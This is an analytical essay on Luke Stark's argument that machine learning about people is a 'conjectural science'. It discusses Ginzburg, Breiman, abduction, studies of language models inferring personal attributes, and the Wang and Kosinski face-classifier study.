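# Luke Stark's "Artificial Intelligence and the Conjectural Sciences"

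## What Stark argues

*Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences* (2023), by Luke Stark, a media scholar at Western University in Canada, examines the reasoning behind machine learning when people use it to judge other people. Machine learning software works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Stark writes about systems for policing, border control, hiring and advertising that take in data about a person and guess something nobody has observed, such as personality, emotional state or criminality. He argues that such guesses cannot have the standing of scientific findings.

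Stark takes a distinction from the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg, who wrote in 1979 about disciplines that work from clues, applies it to machine learning, and then asks what regulators should do with the result. He reports no experiment and builds no system. Cambridge University Press published the article online on 7 August 2023, in volume 8 of *BJHS Themes*, a journal of the British Society for the History of Science. The volume came out of a Cambridge seminar on the histories of AI. Its editors explain in *An introduction to the history of AI* that they wanted to place the technology among older histories of management, statecraft and colonial rule.

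### Induction, deduction and abduction

The argument depends on three terms from logic, which can be illustrated with a wet lawn, an example from Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Deduction reaches a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Someone who knows that rain always wets the lawn, and hears that it rained, can deduce that the lawn is wet. Induction goes from many observed cases to a general pattern. If she checks the grass for a year and finds that nine in ten wet mornings followed a rainy night, she can expect that proportion to hold. Abduction goes from an observation to the explanation that seems best. If she comes home to a wet lawn, she might conclude that it rained, although a sprinkler would also explain the water.

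Stark uses the words in nearly these senses. He describes induction as an appeal to statistical frequency and abduction as inference to the best explanation. He differs slightly from logicians in defining deduction by the necessary effects of a cause. So when he complains that people pass off a guess as a deduction, he means that they treat the guess as certain and causal, even if they haven't written out a proof.

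The machine learning Stark discusses is mostly classification. To build a classifier, engineers give a program many labelled examples, such as emails people have marked as spam or not spam, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. They then test it on labelled examples that were not used in training and count how often its outputs are correct.

### The steps of the argument

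Stark does not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. A conjecture is a conclusion from incomplete information, and reaching one is abduction. It takes a person from small visible facts to something larger that nobody can observe directly.
2. Conjecture suits particular cases and does not repeat reliably. A detail that gives away one patient's illness may mean nothing in the next patient, so the person making the conjecture needs practical judgement, the skill of weighing a case on its own terms. In what Stark calls empirical science, researchers repeat their measurements, arrive at a regularity and test predictions from it, and they pay for this by losing sight of the individual.
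3. Machine learning about people rests on contingent materials. Somebody chose the data, the labels and the use, and the biases of those choices pass into every later prediction. Stark calls the outcome automated conjecture: guesses about people, produced at scale and presented as reliable findings.
4. These methods "leverage induction to present abduction as deduction". The statistics describe a great many people, the guess concerns one of them, and the figures make the guess look certain.
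5. Guesses about the past then turn into forecasts. An account of what happened to be true of some people becomes a claim about what must come next.
6. If the inference itself is faulty, "no amount of technical or regulatory buttressing can ever set them aright". The proposals to ban certain systems follow from here.

Stark says that the fourth step involves the ecological fallacy, by which he means assuming that what is probable across many cases will happen in any one of them. Epidemiologists usually use the term for a narrower mistake, inferring a relation between individuals from figures for groups. A score of 70 per cent does not contain the error Stark describes, since it leaves room for the other 30 per cent, but a recruiter who treats the score as settling the matter does make that error.

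In the fifth step, Stark turns to divination. Historians and soothsayers both study small details for traces of things they can't see, but historians reconstruct the past from incomplete evidence, while soothsayers use present signs to foretell the future. Machine learning researchers call both activities "prediction". Stark borrows a useful distinction from Arvind Narayanan and Matt Salganik, who in 2020 described "inverse" prediction problems, where one sees the output of a process and has to work out the input. Sherlock Holmes does this when he infers a woman's circumstances from the ink on her fingers. Narayanan and Salganik argue that inverse problems tend to be easier than forward ones because noise builds up as a process runs. So good results in recognising what is in an image lend little support to a forecast of what the person in it will do next year.

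Stark also compares automated conjecture to apophenia, the tendency to see patterns and connections that are not there. He borrows the comparison from M.R. Sauter, who called the internet "an apophenic machine" because its links encourage people to relate anything to anything. He admits a large difference between conspiracy theorists, who hold beliefs that no evidence could refute, and engineers, who are supposed to update a model as better data come in. But he thinks both face the same problem with human social life. A regularity in the population need not hold for the individual or last as society changes, and some of it may also come from the way people collected the data.

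Such patterns might not last because of what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. A new way of classifying people changes how they see themselves and behave, so the old description stops fitting them. Stark mentions the Kinsey report, whose statistics helped LGBTQ people see themselves as part of a larger group and contributed to their political emancipation, and contrasts it with the use of classification in compulsory sterilisation and Nazi eugenics. But he mainly uses Hacking to argue that automated systems push people to conform to the categories imposed on them. This is in tension with the rest of his case, because it means looping can make a bad conjecture come true as well as spoil a good one. People who conform become easier to predict, and Stark himself writes in his conclusion that automated conjecture works best once human activity is routine.

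Stark concedes that all science involves some conjecture, and that deep learning may be a useful instrument for researchers who go on observing and testing. He also grants that his two types of science are idealisations, "admittedly oversimplified", and that "empirical" is a misleading name for one of them, because conjecture also starts from observation. Many practitioners, he accepts, would readily admit that their results are partial and depend on context. He objects to the confidence with which others take up those results. These concessions are sensible, but they mean he has to explain how automated conjecture differs from the conjecture in every laboratory.

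### Breiman's two cultures

Stark acknowledges that calling machine learning abductive "may seem paradoxical", and he looks to the history of statistics for support. His best-known source is the statistician Leo Breiman, who divided data analysis into two cultures in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman 2001). Both picture nature as a black box that turns input variables into responses. Data modellers assume a form for what happens inside, such as a linear equation with random noise, and estimate its parameters from the data. Breiman put 98 per cent of statisticians in this group. Algorithmic modellers, who mostly worked in other fields, treat the inside as unknown. They search for any function of the inputs that predicts the responses, and judge it by its accuracy.

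Breiman had come to prefer the algorithmic approach while working as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which compounds contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study every mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which a molecule breaks. Breiman had spectra for 30,000 compounds of known structure. He used 25,000 of them to train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and 5,000 to test it. The tree was 95 per cent accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. A project to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead was less successful. It used more than 450 weather variables over seven years, with the last two years held back as a test, but the final predictor raised too many false alarms to be useful.

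In Stark's reading, algorithmic modellers do not need to know how a process works, and if the model "roughly matched observed results, then such abductive inference was good enough". The first part is fair, but Breiman does not speak of abduction, and "roughly matched" understates the test on unseen cases, by which he counted his own ozone project a failure. He also wanted to understand the process, and advised modellers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". His example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom the standard method, logistic regression, misclassified 17.4 per cent. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reduced the error to 12.3 per cent and identified two important variables that the regression had ranked lower.

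Statistics also includes mechanistic models, which *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) adds to the original two cultures. These models start from an account of how a process works, and they seem closer than either culture to what Stark means by empirical science.

Other parts of the 2001 paper would have supported Stark's argument better than the black box. Breiman observed that many different models often predict about equally well. There are some 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may fit within one per cent of the best while implying that different variables matter. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same incident. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish which explanation is right, and anyone who infers an explanation from a successful model is conjecturing in Stark's sense.

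Breiman also says that the theory of algorithmic modelling assumes only that the cases are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. A good test result is evidence about future cases only while that remains true. The assumption is safe for chlorine but much less safe for job applicants, who change with the labour market and learn what the software rewards. This is Stark's point about repeatability in a form that a statistician could check.

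### Objections to the word "abductive"

Most writers on machine learning would call it induction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as "in essence, automated induction", which is nearly Stark's own phrase, except that Stark uses a different noun in place of "induction". The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch notes that Donald Gillies argued as early as 1996 that machine learning rehabilitates inductive methods, which philosophers had neglected for much of the century. The classification looks right for training, because a program goes from a sample to a general function and no stage requires finding what would explain the sample.

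A classifier also gives no explanation when it is in use. Floridi and colleagues describe inference to the best explanation as generating several hypotheses and comparing them for simplicity, scope and fit with background knowledge. A spam filter returns only a label and perhaps a probability.

There is a formal reply on Stark's side. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term abduction, explained it with a bag of beans. The beans in my hand are white (the result), all the beans in the bag are white (the rule), so perhaps these beans are from the bag (the case). Harvey Mudd College's *Probabilistic Abduction* translates this into the terms of machine learning, with the data as the result, the label as the case, and a model of how labels generate data as the rule. One can then rank the possible labels by Bayes' theorem:

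P(label | data) ∝ P(data | label) × P(label)

The first factor on the right is how probable the data would be if the label were true, and the second is how common the label was to begin with. On this scheme, finding the most probable disease for a set of symptoms counts as a kind of abduction. Floridi and colleagues agree that this is true of medical diagnosis by Bayesian networks, which are models of how probabilities depend on one another.

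However, the reply only works for models that contain such a rule. Many classifiers learn the left-hand side of the formula directly, without modelling how a trait would produce the data. Their output is closer to an inductive generalisation applied to a new case: most people in the sample with these features had this label, so this person probably has it too.

Erik Larson, a computer scientist, goes further and denies that such systems can perform abduction at all. In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he contrasts machines that work by induction with people who make conjectures from context and experience. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, an article based on the book and an interview, illustrates the idea with a wet street. You think of rain, but notice that the sun is out and the pavement is dry, then see a road-washing tanker parked nearby and conclude that it wet the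 street. People find the relevant cause quickly even though the possible causes are endless. Larson told TechTalks that with machine learning "the inferences have to be in the data, so to speak". He thinks adding hand-written rules would not help, because the three kinds of inference are "formally distinct" and no two of them can be combined to produce the third. He dismisses Bayesian networks as "abduction in name only".

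Larson and Stark contradict each other about "abduction", but they use the word differently and agree on much of the substance. Larson means the ability to find the hypothesis worth having, while Stark means a guess from incomplete information, and many such guesses are poor. Floridi and colleagues report a distinction between weak abduction, which is coming up with a plausible hypothesis, and strong abduction, which is choosing the best of several. Stark's thesis requires at most the weak kind, while Larson is asking for something at least as demanding as the strong kind. Stark also writes that AI systems do not have practical judgement and probably never will, which is close to Larson's complaint. The word "conjecture" is also used in different senses. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) follows the philosopher Karl Popper,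 for whom a conjecture is a bold hypothesis that scientists then try to refute. In that sense, the weakness of deep learning is that it lacks conjecture.

Since 2023 the argument has moved to language models, and Larson's position has become harder to hold in its original form. Floridi and colleagues are sceptics who attribute the models' "abductive appearance" to the human explanations in their training text, but they report that the models often perform near human level on a multiple-choice test of abductive reasoning. A comment in *Nature Reviews Physics*, *Understanding emergence in complex systems using abductive AI* (2025), describes abductive reasoning as "now computationally feasible". *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) argues that a system can form explanatory hypotheses without a body or senses. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) replies to such claims that producing a good hypothesis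 does not show how the system arrived at it.

Some media theorists now use language similar to Stark's. Apprich (2025), in *Learning How to Learn*, calls abduction the "missing link" in machine learning, and *Abductive Inference* (2025), a University of Applied Arts Vienna workshop, treated weak abduction as the generation of conjectural models by current AI. Stark's argument does not depend on whether these claims are right, because a language model's ability to propose a good hypothesis in physics would not show that a hiring score measures character.

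### Where the conjecture enters

Stark's text contains a better answer to the objections than the claim that the algorithm performs abduction. He traces the "abductive quality" of AI inference to the contingencies of a system's models, labelled data and uses. A firm that wants software to find reliable employees, for example, has to decide that managers' past ratings stand for reliability, that recorded interviews contain signs of it, and that next year's applicants will resemble those of the past five years. These are guesses about what lies behind something visible. The program then learns to reproduce the ratings by ordinary induction. If the firm announces that its software detects reliability, it has offered one explanation of the software's success. Another possible explanation is that the managers marked people down for their accents and the software learned to do the same.

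Andrews (2025) supports this account from the philosophy of science, arguing in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no use of machine learning is free of theory. Researchers rely on theory when they formulate the problem, collect and curate the data, and design, train and evaluate the model. Those who suppress their assumptions mistake statistical artefacts for real structure. But Andrews still calls machine learning "a formal method of induction", because induction has always needed background assumptions, as philosophers have recognised since Hume. This is awkward for Stark's account. If reliance on human choices were enough to make a method abductive, Galileo's experiments would be abductive too, and the line between conjectural and empirical science would disappear.

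I think the distinction holds only if it is based on repeatability. A physicist who doubts a choice can measure again, with another instrument if necessary. The firm in the example can check its label only against more ratings from the same managers, unless it finds an independent sign of reliability.

The distinction holds only if it is based on repeatability. A physicist who doubts a choice can measure again, with a different instrument if necessary. The firm in the example can check its label only against more ratings from the same managers, unless it finds some independent sign of reliability.

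This limits what the sixth step can support. Abduction is fallible, but that alone does not make it faulty, and Stark counts history, his own example of good scholarship, among the conjectural disciplines. His claim about buttressing is also conditional. Whether a particular inference is faulty depends on whether the label measures the trait and whether the pattern lasts. Engineers can fix some failures of both kinds by collecting better labels or retesting every year, but not where nobody can measure the trait independently. Stark considers inferences about personality, criminality and emotional state beyond repair, largely on historical and conceptual grounds. His main example is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski predicted sexual orientation from photographs. He disputes the study's premises but does not re-examine its numbers.

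## The older sciences of clues and their likeness to machine learning

Stark took the idea of conjectural sciences from Ginzburg's essay *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes* (1980), which covers Renaissance painting, Babylonian omens and the police files of nineteenth-century Paris, but not computers. Ginzburg was best known for his books on witchcraft trials and on the beliefs of a sixteenth-century miller. According to Progressive Geographies' *The Historian as Detective*, he published a short version of the essay in Italian in 1978 and a longer one in 1979, which Anna Davin translated the next year. The Italian title includes the phrase *paradigma indiziario*, which a later translation renders as "evidential paradigm". Stark's title would have sounded much less damning with "evidential" in place of "conjectural".

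### Earlobes, symptoms and tracks

Ginzburg begins with Giovanni Morelli, an Italian with a medical degree who wrote about old paintings in the 1870s under an invented Russian name. Museums had attributed many paintings to the wrong artists, and experts relied on conspicuous features, such as the smile of Leonardo's women, which Morelli pointed out are the easiest to imitate. He looked instead at earlobes, fingernails and the shapes of fingers and toes, which each painter drew from habit and copyists neglected. In Dresden he decided that a reclining Venus, supposedly Sassoferrato's copy of a lost Titian, was an original by Giorgione. Critics called the method mechanical, though Ginzburg suspects that many of them quietly kept using it.

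Sherlock Holmes does much the same in "The Cardboard Box". An old lady receives two severed ears in a parcel, and Holmes notices that one is shaped like hers and concludes that the victim is a close relative. Sigmund Freud read Morelli before he invented psychoanalysis, and wrote in 1914 that Morelli's method was closely related to it, since both uncover hidden things through details other people ignore. Ginzburg thinks the resemblance comes from medicine, which Morelli, Freud and Holmes's creator, Arthur Conan Doyle, had all studied. Doctors use signs on the surface to identify a disease they cannot see.

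Ginzburg then traces the method back to hunters, who worked out which animals had passed from prints and snapped twigs, and to Mesopotamian diviners, who read the future in entrails and in drops of oil on water. In ancient Greece, the followers of Hippocrates recorded every symptom to establish the history of each disease, but accepted that they could not know the disease itself. Ginzburg connects this with an older Greek distinction between the certain knowledge of the gods and human conjecture.

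Much of this knowledge never got into books, or got worse when it did. A lover, a horse-dealer or a card-player learns to read faces by watching them, and Ginzburg contrasts this flexible skill with the "rigid and schematic" treatises of physiognomy. He adds that nobody becomes a connoisseur or a diagnostician simply by applying the rules.

Stark uses the treatises as a warning against machine learning. But the treatises are more like software with hand-written rules, because a classifier learns from examples, as the horse-dealer does. The dealer also finds out when he has misjudged a horse, because he loses money on it, whereas a firm whose software rejects an applicant rarely finds out how well that person would have done the job.

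### Galileo and the "awkward dilemma"

Ginzburg contrasts all these practices with Galileo's science, which relies on measurement and repeated observation. Galileo's physicist ignored smells, tastes and sounds, while a physician of the same period might taste a patient's urine before giving a diagnosis. The more a discipline focuses on individual cases, the harder it is to make rigorous in Galileo's sense. The human sciences therefore faced an "awkward dilemma" between getting significant results from a scientifically weak position and getting meagre results from a strong one. Ginzburg thinks only linguistics has escaped this dilemma.

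Stark reports that Ginzburg calls the second type of science "empirical", but the 1980 English text uses "Galileian". The word "empirical", which Stark himself finds misleading, suggests that the conjectural disciplines lack evidence, when the use of evidence is what they have in common.

The line between the two types is not fixed either. Ginzburg describes how textual criticism, the reconstruction of an author's words from faulty copies, came close to crossing it. Scholars first discarded voice and gesture as irrelevant to the text, and later handwriting, leaving a sequence of words that anyone could reproduce. Their discipline became rigorous in the nineteenth century, although it still dealt with individual works and involved guessing. Statistics began with a similar narrowing, to births and deaths. Ginzburg also mentions Jacob Bernoulli's *The Art of Conjecture* (1713), an early book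 on probability, as an attempt to treat mathematically the problems that diviners had approached.

Engineers who build a classifier also discard everything about a person except the inputs they have chosen. Whether this produces rigour or nonsense depends on what they are looking for. European readers think a poem survives the loss of its author's handwriting, though Ginzburg notes that a Chinese poem might not, because calligraphy counts in Chinese poetry. It is much less clear that a recorded interview can show how reliable a person is.

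### From "conjectural" to "unsound"

Stark credits Ginzburg with observing that phrenology and physiognomy are "quintessentially conjectural", and quotes his sentence about knowledge constructed only through "traces, symptoms, hints". In Ginzburg's essay, that sentence describes Mesopotamian learning, including law and medicine, and the passage does not mention phrenology. Just before it, Ginzburg considers separating "pseudo-sciences" such as divination and physiognomy from "sciences" such as law and medicine. He rejects the distinction as superficial because all of them worked from particular cases by interpreting signs. Stark takes a sentence about what physiognomy shares with law and medicine and applies it only to the pseudosciences.

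Stark also reads too much into the word "abstraction". Ginzburg writes that folk knowledge could not use the "powerful and terrible tool of abstraction", and Stark explains abstraction as the use of inductive evidence to claim causal certainty. Ginzburg's passage does not mention causal certainty. It leads into a discussion of what happened when educated people wrote down knowledge that others had passed on by practice. Ginzburg thinks the written version was usually poorer than the original, but that medicine gained from it. In his conclusion, Stark credits Ginzburg with the observation that conjecture made into a system is "banal, discriminatory and nonsensical". The page he cites contains the awkward dilemma but not this observation.

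Ginzburg's list of conjectural disciplines includes several that nobody would want to ban. In 1880 the biologist Thomas Huxley used the name "Zadig's method" for a procedure common to history, archaeology, geology, physical astronomy and palaeontology. Voltaire's hero Zadig uses tracks to describe a dog and a horse he has never seen. The naturalist Georges Cuvier had claimed that a single cloven hoofprint reveals an animal's teeth, jaws and pelvis. Ginzburg agrees that these sciences are conjectural, since people who cannot repeat a cause have to infer it from its effects. In the same sentence, he mentions phrenology and palaeontology as new disciplines, the first of which soon declined while the second became very successful.

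So a method can be conjectural without being unsound, and something else has to explain why palaeontology lasted and phrenology did not. Ginzburg offers no general test, but the most likely one is whether later evidence can prove the practitioner wrong. A palaeontologist who infers the teeth from the foot may later find the jaw. A phrenologist who found benevolence in a bump on the skull could compare that finding only with what people thought of the man. A firm that checks its hiring software against its managers' ratings is in roughly the same position.

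Stark could reply that his inference is narrower. He calls judgements of personality conjectural and "thus inappropriate for automation", which would rule out conjecture as a general procedure but not its use by skilled people. The treatises of physiognomy support him, as does a warning he quotes from Ginzburg that knowledge of individual differences is "always anthropocentric, ethnocentric, and liable to other specific bias". Ginzburg's example is the Renaissance architect Filarete, who saw that no two buildings were identical but thought that Tartar faces all looked the same until one examined them closely. But textual criticism and medicine both improved when people turned them into general procedures. Even the narrower inference therefore needs evidence about the practice in question, beyond the fact that it is conjectural.

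### Body measurements and fingerprints

The part of the essay closest to present-day AI concerns the police. After France stopped branding criminals in 1832, a repeat offender could pass for a first-time offender by giving a false name. Towards the end of the century, repeat offences made up about half of the cases that came to trial there. In 1879 Alphonse Bertillon, an employee of the Paris prefecture, began measuring prisoners' bodies and recording the figures on cards to identify repeat offenders. As Ginzburg explains, different figures showed that the police had two different people, but identical figures did not prove that they had the same person twice. Bertillon added a "word-portrait" of the nose, eyes and ears, but the descriptions were ambiguous, since it was unclear how a protuberant hooked nose differed from a hooked protuberant one.

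In 1888, the English scientist Francis Galton proposed using fingerprints to identify people, and he acknowledged his predecessors. Purkyně, the founder of the study of tissues, had described nine basic patterns in 1823 and argued that no two people have the same combination. In Bengal, people already marked letters and documents with an inky fingertip. William Herschel, a British district commissioner, came across the custom in 1860 and saw a use for it in governing people who, to British eyes, all looked alike. By 1880 he could report that his district had used prints officially for three years. Ginzburg writes that the administrators took the Bengalis' knowledge and "turned it against them".

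Galton hoped to get more out of the prints than names. He searched them for racial characteristics and failed to find any, but he meant to go on searching among Indian tribes, where he expected "a more monkey-like pattern". (Ginzburg is quoting Galton's book of 1892.)

Galton tried to use fingerprints both to identify people and to infer their race or character. Identification can succeed completely even if the other inference fails. To identify someone, an examiner compares two prints to judge whether they came from the same person, and can take the print again if in doubt. To infer race or character, the examiner needs a rule that connects the print with the trait, and a separate way to establish who has the trait.

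Some of the other figures Ginzburg discusses tried to identify who had made something without trying to read the maker's mind. Giulio Mancini, physician to Pope Urban VIII, worked out a way of telling original paintings from copies by looking at curls of hair and folds of cloth, which he compared to flourishes of the pen. He knew that some of his contemporaries claimed to read a writer's mind from handwriting. According to Ginzburg, this did not interest him, and he took from the new graphology only the idea that handwriting is hard to imitate. Morelli also wanted to know who had painted a picture. Freud, by contrast, used small details to learn what was going on in a person's mind.

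Ginzburg's essay groups identifying people with classifying them, and so does Stark. In an argument about classification, he quotes Ginzburg on the state's "close-meshed net of control", a passage about identification. The difference matters for the policy Stark wants. The success of software that matches faces to passport photographs is not evidence that software can see character in a face, and failures at the second task are not evidence against the first. Fingerprinting in Hooghly, Herschel's district, was accurate and still served colonial rule, so an objection to it has to be political rather than about faulty inference.

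### What Ginzburg thought of AI

The sociologists Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino interviewed Ginzburg in Bologna in May 2025. *Sociologica* published the interview, *Carlo Ginzburg in Conversation with Filippo Barbera and Maurizio Catino*, in April 2026, two months before he died. They asked whether he agreed with those who equate his method with abduction. He did not deny a connection, and pointed out that his essay cites Peirce, but he called the similarity "quite generic". He preferred to start from the documents, and found it more provocative to put Morelli next to Freud than to draw general conclusions about inference. The objections to calling machine learning abductive therefore apply to Stark's argument but not to Ginzburg's essay.

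They also asked Ginzburg whether AI might combine the clue method with quantitative analysis. "I believe so", he answered, though he described himself as "completely ignorant of this subject". He added that AI was probably not as intelligent as it seemed, but might well become so. His answer shows that he did not think his own distinction ruled out the combination, though it is not evidence of what AI can do.

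At the University of California, Los Angeles, he used to type a word such as "bizarre" into the library catalogue and follow up the unexpected titles. He cared whether AI would still let scholars be "taken by surprise", and he distrusted quick confirmation. As a young man he had gone to the archives in Modena with the idea that witchcraft was an elementary form of class struggle, and found the trial of a peasant, Chiara Signorini, whose accusers said she had bewitched the mistress who drove her off her farm. The case fitted his idea so neatly that he was disappointed. The story might have helped Stark's argument, because a classifier can only output one of the labels its makers gave it.

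### Practical judgement

Stark gives no argument of his own for his view that AI systems "do not and likely will not ever" have practical judgement. In a note, he refers to a book by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith and a talk by Mazviita Chirimuuta. Researchers have since tested something close to this weighing of single cases by asking language models, the systems behind chatbots, to infer facts about people from their writing.

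Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 users of Reddit, a discussion site, and asked the models to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of residence. In one example, someone complains of waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers from this clue that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. GPT-4's first guess agreed with the label 85.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex. When the researchers used a commercial tool to delete place names and other identifying details from the comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent, which is still high for text without place names.

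The labels are the weak point. The researchers made them by reading the same profiles, with the help of forum names and search engines that the models did not have, and kept those they felt at least quite certain about. They did not check the labels with the 520 users, so the score measures how often a machine's conjecture agreed with a confident human one.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose identities they could check because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked a model with web search who each person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly and gave no answer for nearly all the rest, at a cost of one to four dollars a person. In another experiment, they matched forum accounts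 to LinkedIn profiles and required 99 per cent of the guesses to be correct. A search for similar profiles found 4.4 per cent of the matches, and adding a model that reasoned about the best candidates raised this to 45.1 per cent.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who advertise their identity are probably easier to find than people who hide it. They also say that the models use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, but more cheaply. Even so, comparing the details of a few candidates and declining to answer when none fits is a large part of weighing a case.

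The clues in such texts are often involuntary, as Morelli's were. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults to judge which personal attributes a model could infer from short passages. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the passages to hide the attribute, they succeeded in 28 per cent of cases. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective. The passages were synthetic, so the figures may not apply to people's own messages.

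Models have done much worse at judging character. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent events in their lives. The adults also filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, and three models estimated their answers from the transcripts. The highest correlation for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation between people. Agreement beyond chance was close to nil. Yet each model gave very similar scores when run three times on the same material, and a recruiter might well mistake that consistency for accuracy.

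These were fairly small models, and later ones may do better. It is also unclear whether poor judgement caused the low scores. The interviews may contain little evidence of personality, and ten questions about oneself are a rough measure of it, so a perceptive human reader might have scored no higher. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) shows how hard such inferences are to check. Its software compiled profiles of 14 people from their social media and scored 97.3 per cent for correctness and completeness combined on plain facts. The participants then rated its inferences about them. Of the 13 ratings below 4, 11 came from two people, which the paper attributes to gaps in their self-perception. That may be right, but if a subject's disagreement is treated as the subject's error, the ratings can hardly show that an inference is wrong, a complaint Freud's critics have long made about him.

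Stark's "likely will not ever" therefore looks wrong as a prediction about reading clues wherever there is a fact to check. He has a stronger case if practical judgement includes deciding whether to make an inference, and he says that some researchers may be in no position to make one. The models of 2023 showed little sign of this kind of judgement. When Staab and colleagues asked for strangers' personal details, Meta's Llama 2 models never refused. Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7 per cent of the requests, but many of the refused requests involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

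## Predicting sexual orientation and personality from photographs

Stark's main example is a 2018 article in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in which Wang and Kosinski reported that software could tell gay from straight people in dating-site photographs of their faces better than human judges could. Two American LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the work "junk science". In the dispute that followed, people mixed up three questions: whether the correlation between facial images and sexual orientation also appears in new photographs, what produces it, and what anyone can infer from it about a particular person.

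### The study and its scores

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public dating profiles. They inferred each user's sexual orientation from the sex of the partner they were looking for. About half the photographs were of people looking for a same-sex partner.

They used VGG-Face, an existing neural network that other researchers had built to recognise the same person in different pictures and had trained on a million photographs of 2,622 celebrities. Leuner (2018) rebuilt the system for a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study*, which explains the steps. Removing the network's last layer leaves 4,096 numbers for each face, which people generally can't interpret. The researcher condenses these into a smaller set and fits a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and turns the total into a probability that the person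 is gay. The researcher fits separate models for men and women.

With one photograph of each person, the software scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. With five photographs, it scored 91 and 83 per cent. Human judges who saw single photographs scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women.

These figures measure how well the software ranks people, not the share of people it classified correctly. The 81 per cent is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. This measure, called the area under the curve (AUC), does not depend on how common gay people are or on the cutoff between "gay" and "straight".

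Even Kosinski and Wang, who ran the study, make this mistake. Their *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, compares their 91 per cent with the 93 per cent that one would get by calling everybody straight. But the 93 per cent is the share of people labelled correctly, and on the measure they used, calling everybody straight would score 50 per cent.

### Stark's reading

Stark begins with the paper's introduction, where the authors call physiognomy "a mix of superstition and racism disguised as science", but complain that the resulting taboo has led people to presume that faces and character have no connection. Their evidence for a connection is that people can judge strangers from their faces, although such judgements "are not very accurate". They reason that if people are sometimes right, a machine with many examples might find cues that people miss. Stark thinks this lets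 conjecture in "through the back door", because it treats an occasional good guess as a reason to expect a law. He argues that everyday impressions lose whatever value they had when someone aggregates them into general rules, and that the gap between the two kinds of knowledge is "conceptually impossible" to bridge.

This misdescribes what the software did. It learned from what users had declared about themselves, not from anyone's impressions of them, and the human judges took part only in a comparison. The weak human judgements gave the authors a reason to look for a pattern, which they then tested for on photographs not used in training. Distinguishing between kinds of inference can't show in advance that the pattern is absent.

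Stark's criticism of the authors' conclusions is stronger. They reported that gay men had more feminine faces than straight men, and that lesbians had more masculine faces than straight women. They connected this with prenatal hormone theory, which holds that hormone levels in the womb influence both sexual orientation and face shape. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* explains that they measured femininity by training another network to tell women from men and using its estimate of how likely a face was to be female. A narrow jaw could raise that estimate, but so might make-up or the camera angle.

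The paper also presented its findings as an advance in understanding the origins of sexual orientation. In their reply, Kosinski and Wang deny that the study was about origins, yet they cite its agreement with the hormone theory as support for the classifier. They also defend the physiognomists' main claim, that the face shows character to some extent, arguing that people guess strangers' traits slightly better than chance. Stark is fair to see physiognomy returning here, but that doesn't show whether the correlation is real.

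### Face shape or presentation?

In January 2018, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov published the best-known rival explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*. They noticed that in the study's composite faces, the average straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow and the average gay man seemed to be wearing glasses. They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

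The answers fitted the composites. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more often than straight people, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Wang and Kosinski had speculated that hormones might account for gay men's fainter beards. But men in their forties had about as much facial hair whichever sex they were attracted to, so fashion seems a likelier explanation. Straight men were also more likely to work outdoors, which is a simpler explanation than testosterone for their darker skin in the composites.

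Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the survey to make the same kind of guess as the software. Given one straight woman and one lesbian, they guessed that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossed a coin if both or neither did. They were right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six more questions, about things such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised the figure to 70 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the software. When they guessed instead that the taller woman was the lesbian, they were right only 51 per cent of the time.

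So presentation could account for all of the software's score for women, but this does not prove that it did, because the survey and the photographs were of different women. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the software did better.

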